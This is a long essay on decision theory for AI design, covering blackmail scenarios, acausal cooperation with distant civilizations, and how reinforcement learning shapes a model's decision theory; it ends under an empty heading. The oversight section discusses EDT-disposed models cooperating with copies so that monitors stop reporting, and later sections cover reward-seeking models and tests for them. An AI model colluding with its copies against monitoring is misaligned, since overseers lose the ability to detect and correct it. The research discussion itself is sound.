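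Yudkowsky and Soares compare what each agent thinks would have happened if it had paid. Suppose there is a scandal and both have refused. The CDT agent thinks it would have lost $250 million, which could happen only if a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come and it would have lost the same $150 million.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5 includes part of the model's reasoning about this case, with the same $100 million and $150 million. The model refused to pay. But it recognized the problem and recalled the published answer, so its refusal is weak evidence about what it would do with real money.

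Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the usual self-knowledge defense of EDT in the smoking case fails here, because an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, even if it already expects to pay.

A designer might doubt that her AI will ever meet such a reliable predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give an example without one. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. When the light is red, he can pay $1 to make it red in any later round, however the coin landed. His captors then erase his memory. He is sure that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he now sees red.

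If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, there are two possibilities. Either the first light was red, so that the second tells him nothing and torture is 90% likely, or the first was green and the second red, which makes it 50% likely. He can't tell which, so his confidence falls somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although the coin has already landed and he would only be blurring the signal. (The calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason when one doesn't know which round it is.)

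Isaacs and Levinstein think this vindicates David Lewis's old charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational." In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) defends EDT and argues that people make better decisions when they think about what those decisions reveal. Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's view that an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and that EDT doesn't recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but still count John's dollar against EDT.

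An EDT agent's best defense is to decide early. Before any letter arrives, it prefers an expected loss of $0.6 million to one of $100.2 million, so by its own standards it should commit itself to refusing. This works even if the researcher has already made the prediction, because the agent treats its commitment as evidence of what the researcher predicted. A defender of EDT in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly advises an agent to make itself updateless with respect to its current beliefs. But the agent has to think of this before it reads the letter.

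*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein 2017) offers a defense that still works afterward. If the researcher predicts the AI by simulating it, the AI can't know whether it is the original or the simulation. The simulated AI reads the letter whether or not there is a scandal, so reading it is much weaker evidence of one. With the figures above, the AI should think a scandal less than 1% likely even if it refuses, so it refuses. The defense assumes that the AI cares about the real company's money even if it might be a simulation, and it fails if the researcher predicts the AI without simulating it.

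### Causal agents can be exploited too

An AI that follows CDT ignores the letter, but it is vulnerable to the seller from earlier, who offers two boxes for $1 each and puts $3 in any box he expects the customer not to buy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) extends this example so that the customer is certain to lose money. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the customer that he won't come if she pays him 20 cents.

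On Monday, the customer views her Tuesday purchase as an outsider would. She knows she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays 20 cents to prevent the purchase. She could have turned down both offers and lost nothing, but she can't trust herself to do that, because on Tuesday she will follow CDT and judge one of the boxes to be a bargain.

The seller doesn't have to predict her well, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict her. Suppose he is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.20 instead of $3 in each box he fills. She will value at least one box at $1.10 or more, but the one she buys holds the money 45% of the time, so it is worth 99 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

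Tossing a coin would help the customer if the seller couldn't predict the result. But CDT never gives her a positive reason to toss one, and a seller who saw her do it could empty the boxes. More promisingly, she could consider several probability distributions over the boxes' contents and judge each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. She would then buy neither box, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their example as devastating for CDT in its usual form, though not for every variant.

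They also concede that EDT agents can change their plans as they learn more, and cite XOR blackmail as an example. Soares and Fallenstein describe another case, in which a cautious extortionist has a computer virus that will crash the market and cost an AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The extortionist would lose as much in a crash, and so releases the virus only if sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents both pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the AI had a fixed policy of refusing, the extortionist would never have released the virus.

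| Scheme | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Two boxes at $1 each | Buys one | Buys neither | Buys neither |
| Market-crashing virus | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

A designer who wants an AI that nobody can exploit therefore has little reason to choose CDT over EDT. FDT does best in all three cases, but nobody yet knows how to program it in general. An FDT agent needs to know how the output of its decision procedure affects everything else, including other agents' predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent has this information, and say that working out how to get it may be the largest open problem for their theory.

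### Threats from distant agents

An AI that takes distant agents into account might also respond to their threats, including threats from agents whose existence it has only inferred. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives an AI some protection. Since nothing the AI does can affect a distant agent, it has no reason to give in, unless it suspects that it is inside a simulation the agent is running. Someone who thinks distant threats are a greater danger than lost cooperation could reasonably prefer an AI that follows CDT.

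Designers could try to build an AI that cooperates acausally but never gives in to threats. The two may be compatible, because evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require an agent to model others in detail or to answer their demands. Others also have less reason to threaten an agent that is known to refuse.

That policy is hard to make precise. The AI would have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer, and some agents might carry out threats even against those who never give in. The AI would also need to have the policy before it started thinking about who might threaten it, for the same reason that an EDT agent has to commit before it reads the letter.

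### Oversight

Even if no distant agent exists, designers may not want AI systems to cooperate acausally with one another. Companies already use AI to help monitor AI. While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a Claude-based system to search records of the model's behavior for anything worrying, and people reviewed the worst cases.

In the same system card, Anthropic notes that models disposed toward EDT might cooperate better with each other, even without interacting. This could make it harder to use such models to monitor one another, because a monitor is useful only if it reports what it finds. The disposition is hard to confine to distant civilizations, because the reasoning for helping a similar AI in another galaxy applies more strongly to a copy in the same data center.

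One answer is that cooperation between copies is dangerous only if the copies want something their overseers don't, since copies of a fully aligned AI would cooperate in reporting problems. But companies monitor their models because they can't be sure the models are aligned, so they can't assume alignment when deciding which models to trust as monitors.

Anthropic also mentions that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with models disposed toward EDT, which could help people as well as other AI systems. But this possible benefit doesn't remove the problem with monitoring, and a company might reasonably give that problem more weight while its methods for checking alignment are still poor.

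The Manifund proposal leaves room for a compromise in which only some systems are causal. A company might, for example, use causal models as monitors and let other models reason more freely about decision theory. According to the proposal, this requires care that companies probably won't take by default.

Designers would need to be careful about what else the causal systems do. If these systems helped design later models, or advised people on designing them, they could spread their own decision theory. Anyone who could predict them could also exploit them. And causal decision theory doesn't guarantee that models won't work together, because causal agents can still cooperate when they can communicate or expect to deal with each other again.

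Designers could also give a causal AI the cooperative values described earlier. It would then help distant civilizations but would have no reason to favor its copies just because they reason alike.

### Whether intervening would help

Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project through Manifund, thought it very promising. His main concern was that acausal interactions are so hard to think about that the team might well make no progress. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that progress could turn out to be harmful.

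An attempt to make AI systems better at acausal cooperation might produce systems that give in to blackmail or are harder to monitor. Their decisions might also be too weakly correlated with those of aliens for cooperation to be worthwhile, in which case they would waste resources on it. But successfully discouraging acausal cooperation could forfeit enormous gains. Someone unsure about these possibilities may not know whether to want such an attempt to succeed.

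That uncertainty matters more if the results are permanent. Suppose a designer thinks that building cooperation in has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, compared with leaving it out. Building it in now is worth 20 on average. If she could wait until she knew which it was, she would build it in only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 60. If the chance that she can still build it in by then is k, waiting is worth 60k, which is more than 20 when k is above one third.

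People who worry about lock-in would say that k might be lower than that. Their opponents can accept this and still object to acting now, because building in EDT could cause the lock-in the designer was trying to prevent.

A designer would do better with an intervention she could undo if she learned it was harmful, because she would get most of the benefit of waiting without the risk of missing her chance to act. This is a reason to help AI systems reason well about decision theory while leaving open which theory they follow, as most of the Manifund team's work has done. That work may not be entirely neutral, however, since models that understand decision theory better also tend to agree more with evidential decision theory (EDT).

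Larsen supported the project despite his doubts. He thought it was good for some people to be working on the problem and trusted this team to be thoughtful about the tradeoffs. He also noted that one of the main funders of such research would not fund it. Some months later, when he saw that fewer people had donated than he expected, he gave the project the rest of the money he had to distribute.

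## Whether cooperation with distant civilizations would pay

Larsen's worry that progress might be harmful depends partly on whether an AI would get more of what humans value by helping distant civilizations. All four positions on what designers should do depend on this too. Designers lose nothing by keeping such help out if it would be a loss even by the standards of evidential decision theory (EDT), but if it would bring large gains, an AI trained to refuse would forgo them.

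### A condition for many agents

Suppose an AI can help other value systems at a cost c, measured in what humans value. For each distant agent, multiply the correlation (how much the AI's helping raises the probability that the agent helps too) by the benefit b that the agent's help would bring to human values. An AI that follows EDT should help if these products add up to more than c:

sum of (correlation × b) > c

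With one distant agent, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this is the threshold of 1/2 from the two-player game. In the earlier example of a billion agents, each correlated at 1%, the left side is 20 million, and cooperation seems almost certain to be worthwhile.

But some of those billion agents share human values. When one of them helps others, she gives up resources she would have spent on things humans also want. This is a loss by human values wherever it happens, so b is negative for her. If she is in the same position as our AI, b is −c.

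Suppose that m distant agents share our values and n agents don't. Write s for the AI's correlation with each agent who shares our values, and d for its correlation with each agent whose values differ. Helping is then worthwhile if

n × d × b > c + m × s × c

In a large universe, the AI's own cost (the first c on the right) is too small to matter. Dividing by what remains on the right gives

(n/m) × (d/s) × (b/c) > 1

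The table uses a million agents of each kind, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

| Correlation with agents who share our values | Correlation with agents who don't | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 20,000 | 10,001 | +9,999 |
| 3% | 1% | 20,000 | 30,001 | −10,001 |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | 200 | 301 | −101 |

Weakening every correlation a hundredfold shrinks the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. So a vast universe makes up for correlations being weak overall, but not for their being much weaker with agents who want different things. With these numbers, cooperation produces a gain only if d is more than half of s.

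### Treutlein's bargaining model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reaches a similar condition by treating evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as a bargaining problem. Each player lives in a part of the universe that no other player can affect. Each has a type, which covers her values and abilities, and can only assign probabilities to the other players' types. Her payoff is the sum of the value she places on what happens in each part of the universe. This suits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness.

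One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of player. A cooperative act provides 2 units of value to each type, and a selfish act provides 3 to the actor's own type and nothing to the other. Suppose all players are certain to make the same choice. With one other player, cooperating yields 4 (2 from each player), while acting selfishly yields 4.5, because the other player has a 50% chance of sharing one's type and providing another 3. Acting selfishly is therefore better even though the choices are perfectly correlated. With ten other players, cooperating yields 22 and acting selfishly yields 18, because the player's own contribution is a smaller share of the total.

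When there are very many players, only the other players' contributions matter. A compromise then benefits a player if she expects to gain more from other types than she loses from her own type compromising too. If she is sure that everyone shares her type, she has nothing to gain. Treutlein shows that the same calculation can account for doubts about correlation by giving less weight to agents who may be uncorrelated with her. So if two value systems are equally common, but she correlates three times as strongly with agents who share her values, her own side gets 75% of the weight.

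In the earlier table, a ratio of three to one made cooperation a loss. But that game had a fixed exchange rate, and often the first resources spent on a goal achieve more than later ones. Treutlein studies two types who can each divide their resources between both value systems, with diminishing returns to each. His formulas give the following gains over what each type could get by pursuing only its own values:

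| Weight on agents who share one's values | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of resources (a billion units available) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

(These percentages leave out agents who are entirely uncorrelated, whose contributions stay the same whatever one does.)

Once most of the weight is on one's own side, the gains nearly vanish with square-root returns but remain much larger with logarithmic returns. This is because, with logarithmic returns, a small share of a huge budget already gives the other side most of what it wants. Estimating the gains therefore requires knowing both how quickly returns diminish and how strong the correlations are.

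The players also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein proves that they can avoid wasting opportunities only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their values. Oesterheld had suggested finding the weights by putting everyone's values on a common scale, but Treutlein objects that this could leave some players worse off than they would be without cooperating. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, is a plausible candidate. Similar reasoners might all pick it because it stands out.

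Treutlein also shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium for players who treat their choices as evidence. In a "dependency equilibrium", each player's act has the highest expected utility given what it indicates about the others' acts. There is such an equilibrium for any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as the one where each player pursues her own values. A player can therefore coherently believe that others will adopt a compromise if she does. But many outcomes qualify, and the proof doesn't show that anyone's choice is evidence about what distant agents do.

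Treutlein deliberately does not address where correlations come from. His model has a finite number of agents, although he thinks an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL. It assumes that players start with the same prior probabilities and commit to the compromise once, without revising it as they learn. He warns that relaxing the shared-prior assumption could reduce the gains or undermine the analysis altogether. Having more players may not help much if there are about as many types as players.

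### Unequal partners

Civilizations with different abilities have more to exchange, but it is harder to say which of their acts correspond. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden imagines Alice, who wants paperclips, and Bob, who wants staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob lives elsewhere in the universe and can make either for $6.

Making staples and making paperclips are different acts, so it isn't obvious why one should be evidence of the other. Finnveden suggests that Alice and Bob each face a more abstract choice of whether to follow a procedure that looks for a policy benefiting everyone who follows it. Suppose Bob is 10 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if Alice does, and vice versa.

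If Alice and Bob are the only two agents, no deal benefits them both. Alice can make six staples for Bob by giving up one paperclip. Because her cooperation makes his only 10 percentage points more likely, she gains on average only if he would make more than ten paperclips in return. But Bob gives up a staple for each paperclip he makes, and a 10-point increase in his chance of receiving six staples gains him only 0.6 staples on average.

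Suppose the universe contains a huge number of agents like Alice and equally many like Bob, and that each is correlated at 20% with agents who share its goal. Suppose also that for each paperclip the Alices give up, the Bobs give up k staples to make k paperclips.

- The Alices gain if 0.1 × k is more than 0.2 × 1, so k must be above 2.
- The Bobs gain if 0.1 × 6 is more than 0.2 × k, so k must be below 3.

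Any k between 2 and 3 benefits both sides. If one group is larger, a different k can make up for it, so whether a deal exists depends on the relative correlations rather than the groups' relative sizes. With Alice's sixfold advantage at making staples, a deal is possible as long as the correlation between the two groups is more than about 41% of the correlation within them.

An aligned AI could be in Alice's position, able to help others a great deal with little loss to the people it serves. It could then accept worse correlations than an AI without that advantage. But it would need to estimate k well, and the agents on the other side would need to reach a compatible estimate. Finnveden points out that each side might also overestimate how common agents like it are, because its own existence is evidence for them.

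Potential partners also differ in how ready they are to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* notes that some know more than others about which values exist, and some have invested heavily in other priorities. Some may think about cooperation more often because they are used to having opponents.

A deal between two parties can harm a third. In one of Finnveden's games, i and j can each press a button that gives the other $3 but costs the presser and a bystander, k, $1 each. If both press, i and j each gain $2 and k loses $2. A third button lets k pay $1 to give i and j $1 each. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, which isn't enough to compensate k and still leave i and j with $2 each. So i and j have no reason to include k, and k would rather nobody had cooperated. Treutlein proves that in some games every stable outcome leaves somebody worse off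 than if each player had pursued only her own values.

Designers therefore can't assume that humanity would gain just because cooperators gain in total. An AI in k's position would do best to look for partners of its own, but it might be unable to tell that it was in that position.

### Which values would gain

Acausal cooperation favors values that many cooperating agents hold and that concern the whole universe.

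In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much weight we should give to the values of a randomly chosen civilization compared with our own. People who ignore ECL still care about such a civilization to the extent that its values overlap with theirs. Call the average overlap f, where 1 means complete agreement. Taking ECL into account raises the weight to

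f + (1 − f) × b/a

Here a is our average correlation with other civilizations when those that share our values count for more, and b is the average when those that don't share them count for more. (This b is a correlation, unlike the benefit above.)

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18%. He gives a one-in-three chance that he would end up with fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, which a third of evolved civilizations might share. Otherwise he expects to have complicated values that overlap by about 10% with those of others. He also guesses that b is a third of a. The weight on a random civilization then rises from 18% to about 45%, a factor of about 2.5. He calls these numbers wild guesses and thinks further work would put the factor between 1.5 and 10.

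If b/a were close to zero, the weight would stay near f. An AI that served human values would still help aliens whose values resembled ours, but acausal cooperation would give it hardly any further reason to help anyone.

Finnveden leaves out civilizations that have lost control to misaligned AI. He thinks adding them would change the estimate little, because he doesn't expect them to be much more common than the civilizations he includes, and we have less reason to expect their choices to match ours.

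Among human values, concern about suffering could gain the most weight from acausal cooperation. Finnveden observes that some people's idea of a good future depends on many specifically human details, while their idea of a bad one requires only suffering. Suppose ten times as many distant agents share these people's view of suffering as share their view of a good future, but the first group's choices correlate with theirs half as strongly on average. Preventing suffering then becomes five times as important relative to building that good future. So an aligned AI that cooperated acausally might put more effort into preventing suffering, and less into specifically human projects, than the people it served would have chosen without considering ECL.

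### Do agents correlate mainly with those who share their values?

DiGiovanni argues that ECL may give people little guidance even if they accept a decision theory that supports it. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies this objection to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. On this model, d is much smaller than s in the condition above, so most of the cooperation that an AI's choice is evidence of comes from agents who share its values, and is a loss by those values.

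*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Jim Buhler, 2023) gives a detailed version of the argument, though Buhler thinks DiGiovanni makes the case better. Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if both accept EDT, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Agents are most likely to be this similar if they have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture, but that origin will also have shaped what they value.

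Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Unrelated species can evolve to resemble each other, but less often. He also asks whether Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match her own choice before lunch or that of a random cooperator from another part of the universe. Most people would bet on her choice before lunch, because she had the same values then.

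The argument has to change before it applies to distant civilizations. Except for those in other branches of a quantum universe, they share no genes or experiences with us, whether or not they agree with us. So the premise has to be that similar histories tend to produce both similar decisions and similar values. This weaker claim is plausible, but we can't infer from it how much smaller d is than s.

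Buhler also argues that these correlations are fragile, because a change of mood or a different messenger could lead Alice to another conclusion. But the same fragility would also weaken her correlation with agents who share her values. If both correlations fall by the same proportion, that doesn't change whether the condition is met.

There seems to be no direct reply to DiGiovanni's 2025 post, but Finnveden had considered both sides of the question in 2023. He points out that we correlate most strongly with near-copies, who surely share our values, but that agents who resemble us only loosely may vastly outnumber them. Suppose there are a million such agents for each near-copy, and our correlation is 50% with the near-copy and 0.01% with each of the others. The near-copy then adds 0.5 expected cooperators, and the others add 100 in total. This strengthens the case for cooperation only if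 the larger group includes many agents with different values, and Finnveden concedes that shared values might be one of the resemblances that matter for correlation.

His main argument for correlation across values is that the case for ECL is nearly the same whoever considers it. Some people concerned with the long-term future mostly want to create good things, and others mostly want to prevent suffering. Each group can reason that if its members help the other group, distant members of the other group will probably help them. The reasoning is the same for both groups, so a person who accepts it seems to gain equal evidence about both. But people have already observed a good deal about how others respond to such arguments. A person's own decision may therefore be evidence mainly about agents who are especially like her, perhaps in their values too.

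Finnveden is uncertain, but concludes that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about how people with different values decide as about how people who share his values decide. This is a guess about humans with different priorities, and the figure for aliens could be lower. At 10%, with equal numbers on each side, helping would be worthwhile only if each side could give the other more than ten times what it gave up. That would still favor help that takes little from the giver and is very valuable to the recipient, as in the modest version of Oesterheld's proposal, but would rule out an even division of resources.

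A supporter of ECL could try to raise the figure by returning to the more general choice of whether to commit to cooperating at all, which agents with very different values can also face. But a human who has committed to cooperating must choose again when she later has a chance to sacrifice her own interests to benefit strangers, and by then she knows much more about her particular situation. Her choice may then be evidence only about agents in similar situations, many of whom may share her values.

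People whose decisions correlate with those of agents with different values still need to know what those agents want. Buhler doubts that anyone can find out with a reasonable amount of effort, and advises people to act as if they had never heard of ECL. Finnveden is willing to rely on rough guesses, such as that most aliens would like access to more space and would rather deal with cooperative neighbors than hostile ones. Guesses like these might give designers enough reason to avoid making an AI spiteful, but they are too rough for an AI to work out how to divide a galaxy.

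The Evidentialist's Wager doesn't answer DiGiovanni, because even under EDT one shouldn't help if d is too small. A comment on Finnveden's post makes a related point about a wager for acting as if one's correlations were high. The high correlations might all be with agents who share one's values, in which case the wager wouldn't change what one should do.

### What changes for an advanced AI

An advanced AI could know much more than we do about which values evolution and technology tend to produce and how to promote them. That would help with Buhler's worry about what distant agents want. But learning what they have chosen can remove the AI's reason to cooperate. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of objections and answers, notes that learning about a partner seems to help acausal trade but hurt ECL, and suggests that the two cases may involve learning different kinds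 of things. Ideally, an AI would study what others value and what they could do, but avoid finding out whether they cooperate until it had committed itself.

An AI could also make a lasting commitment to cooperate. A person who resolves to help strangers may change her mind, but an AI might be able to alter itself so that it wouldn't, or its designers might build the disposition in. The decision that mattered would then be the general one to adopt a cooperative disposition, and it is easiest to defend the claim that agents with different values make correlated choices at that level. If the designers make that decision, what matters is how closely their choice correlates with those of other designers, because the AI only carries it out.

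Finnveden expects evolved species to think more like one another than like AI systems, and to face more similar decisions. An AI's choices might therefore correlate poorly with those of biological aliens, even if the AI served human values perfectly. But if other civilizations have also handed their decisions to AI systems, our AI's choice only has to be evidence about what those systems choose.

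DiGiovanni's objection could be weaker for aligned AI. In humans, the same history shapes how we reason and what we care about, but an aligned AI's reasoning and values might have different sources. Two civilizations could independently discover similar ways of building intelligent systems and give them different goals. Their AIs would then reason alike while serving different values, which is what ECL requires. But an AI that learns to reason from its makers' writings will pick up their values along with their habits of thought, as today's language models do. It is unclear to what extent more advanced systems would separate the two.

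Misaligned AI systems elsewhere might resemble our AI as well. An aligned AI could then have reason to trade with systems whose goals humans find worthless, provided they did enough for human values in return. If EDT is common among AIs and rare among evolved species, even a human who accepts EDT might make choices that correlate more with the average AI's than with those of the average member of an evolved species. Finnveden expects an offsetting effect, because the AIs would doubt that their own choices were much evidence of what evolved species would do.

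Greater power doesn't by itself make cooperation worthwhile, because it increases both the sacrifices and the benefits. Greater power does help if returns diminish. In Treutlein's logarithmic case, with a weight of 75% on one's own side, the gain from cooperation is about 17% with 100 units of resources and 30% with a billion.

It is unclear whether human values have the kind of diminishing returns that would make cooperation worthwhile. Most people would be satisfied with far less than a galaxy, so they would give up little by being generous. But if they would be just as satisfied knowing that one flourishing civilization existed somewhere, they have little to gain from what distant agents do for them. In Treutlein's model, the gains go to people who want something in every part of the universe but don't need much of each part. People who want as much happiness as possible don't have diminishing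 returns, so they gain from cooperation only where civilizations differ in what they can provide with few resources, as Alice and Bob do.

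## What ordinary training rewards

An AI that could gain from cooperating with distant civilizations won't necessarily do so. If its designers don't specify whether it should, its disposition will come from training. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries different responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Although nobody writes a decision theory into this process, RL can produce a system that behaves as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends or one that behaves as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, depending on where the scores come from.

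### Learning from past payoffs

Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and keeps a running average of each choice's payoff. It starts by taking one box in 100 rounds and both boxes in another 100, and the predictor foresees 99% of its choices. The million is there in 99 of the one-box rounds but only one of the two-box rounds, so one-boxing has paid $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. The learner takes one box from then on because that choice has the higher average.

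An EDT agent calculates the same two figures, because the average payoff in past one-box rounds is an estimate of the expected payoff given one-boxing. Oesterheld put the general conclusion in the title of a 2018 paper, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. A causal decision theorist would object that the records don't show what the other choice would have paid in the same round.

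This result depends on the predictor foreseeing each individual choice. Suppose the learner chooses using a random number that the predictor can't foresee. The predictor knows only that the learner takes one box half the time, so he fills the opaque box in half the rounds. The box is then full equally often whichever choice the learner makes. One-boxing pays $500,000 on average and two-boxing pays $501,000, so the same learning method now leads the learner to take both boxes.

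### Ratifiable policies

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study predictors who know a learner's policy, meaning the probability that it picks each act, but not its next act. They consider this more realistic for AI, because an AI can choose more or less at random while anyone who has its code can estimate the probabilities. The description fits language models well, since two copies of a model that read the same text have the same probability of giving each answer but may still answer differently.

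In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box always holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But in every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so a learner that compares its acts will take both boxes more and more often, and its average payoff will fall from 10 toward 5.

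A policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy could get 15 instead of 10 by taking both. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 0 instead of 5 by taking one. Roughly, a CDT agent that learned it had a ratifiable policy would see no reason to depart from it.

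Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act will bring and, as it gains experience, increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. The proof assumes that these estimates become accurate for whatever policy the learner settles on. If that policy weren't ratifiable, some other act would bring more reward under it. The estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

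The result extends to games between copies. If both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only her own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects a man to be in. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city half the time. But a learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can never settle on that policy.

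The theorem also assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that gives up two-boxing early may never learn that it yields 5 more, and could keep taking one box forever. In that case Bell and colleagues can show only that the acts the learner still takes must all yield the same reward, which is trivially true if it takes only one. So a system that occasionally defects will learn that defecting yields more reward, but if a system already always cooperates, training has no defections to reinforce.

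Similar problems can arise outside games. Bell and colleagues imagine a test in which a self-driving car is randomly assigned to drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving performs better. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that the cars avoid risks and start cutting them off. The test misses this effect of being known to drive carefully.

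### When an overseer assigns the score

An AI's training records will never include a payoff from a distant civilization, so the AI can't learn from results whether helping one is worthwhile. It could still learn from someone's opinion. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes an agent that tries to maximize a score that an overseer gives it after it acts. The overseer, which might be a person or software, bases the score on how much good it expects the act to have done. The agent uses one decision theory to decide how to get a high score, and the overseer may use another to work out the score.

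Whether the overseer's or the agent's decision theory determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer scores it by counting the money afterward. She will give the same score whether she follows CDT or EDT, so the agent's own theory determines its choice. An EDT agent takes one box because it expects her to count more money if it does, and a CDT agent takes both because that adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

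Now suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but never sees the money. If she calculates the score using EDT, she scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. If she uses CDT and thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full, the scores are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. The agent's act causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents make the same choice. They take one box if the overseer uses EDT and two if she uses CDT.

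Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who accepts CDT believes that it probably got the million. But if she reports that estimate, she trains the agent to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. She must either give scores she knows are inaccurate or accept an agent that chooses wrongly by her standards.

As an example of a case where the overseer sees only the act, Oesterheld gives a choice that correlates with the choices of agents in faraway parts of the universe. If an AI recommends giving resources to a distant civilization, a rater can judge the recommendation only by her own decision theory, even if she has never heard of the subject. Human raters may therefore teach a model an attitude toward acausal cooperation without meaning to. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers two untested speculations: that raters favor one-boxing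 because it sounds more thoughtful and cooperative, and that models may also have picked it up from online writing about decision theory.

Oesterheld argues that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern should have her score the agent's actions before she learns the results. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she bases her scores on both the action and its results, the designers need to get both her theory and the agent's right. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its situation and wants a high score, and he leaves open which theory RL would give such an agent.

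### Models that want a high score

Earlier in 2026, Alex Mallen, who writes for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that reward-seeking models will probably behave as CDT recommends, according to the August 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. A reward-seeking model has come to care about whatever produces its reward rather than the task its designers had in mind. The theorem about ratifiable policies supports the same conclusion. When training scores a model against its own copies, defecting raises the score of the copy that defects, whatever the others do.

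Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a related point about a broader class of models, including those that want to succeed at a task as well as those that want reward. Such models might be less likely to collude, because each cares only about how its current task goes. But a selfish agent doesn't have to follow causal decision theory. Two selfish copies that both follow EDT will cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each for its own gain. Mallen's conclusion therefore requires the model both to be selfish and to ignore what its choice reveals about its copies.

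Selfishness alone would be enough to prevent a model from cooperating with distant civilizations. A model that wants only a high score on its current task gains nothing from what aliens do, so it has no reason to help them even if it reasons by EDT. An AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense is trying to do what its operator wants, so it is not a reward-seeker. Mallen's argument applies to it only if habits of causal reasoning that training rewards persist in a model with better goals.

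It is also uncertain how often training produces reward-seekers. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different points in its RL training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what some other authority likes. They then checked whom the model tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and not finding the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had found. This is one small replication on one model, but it suggests that RL doesn't always make a model care about its grader.

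### Training Kimi against itself

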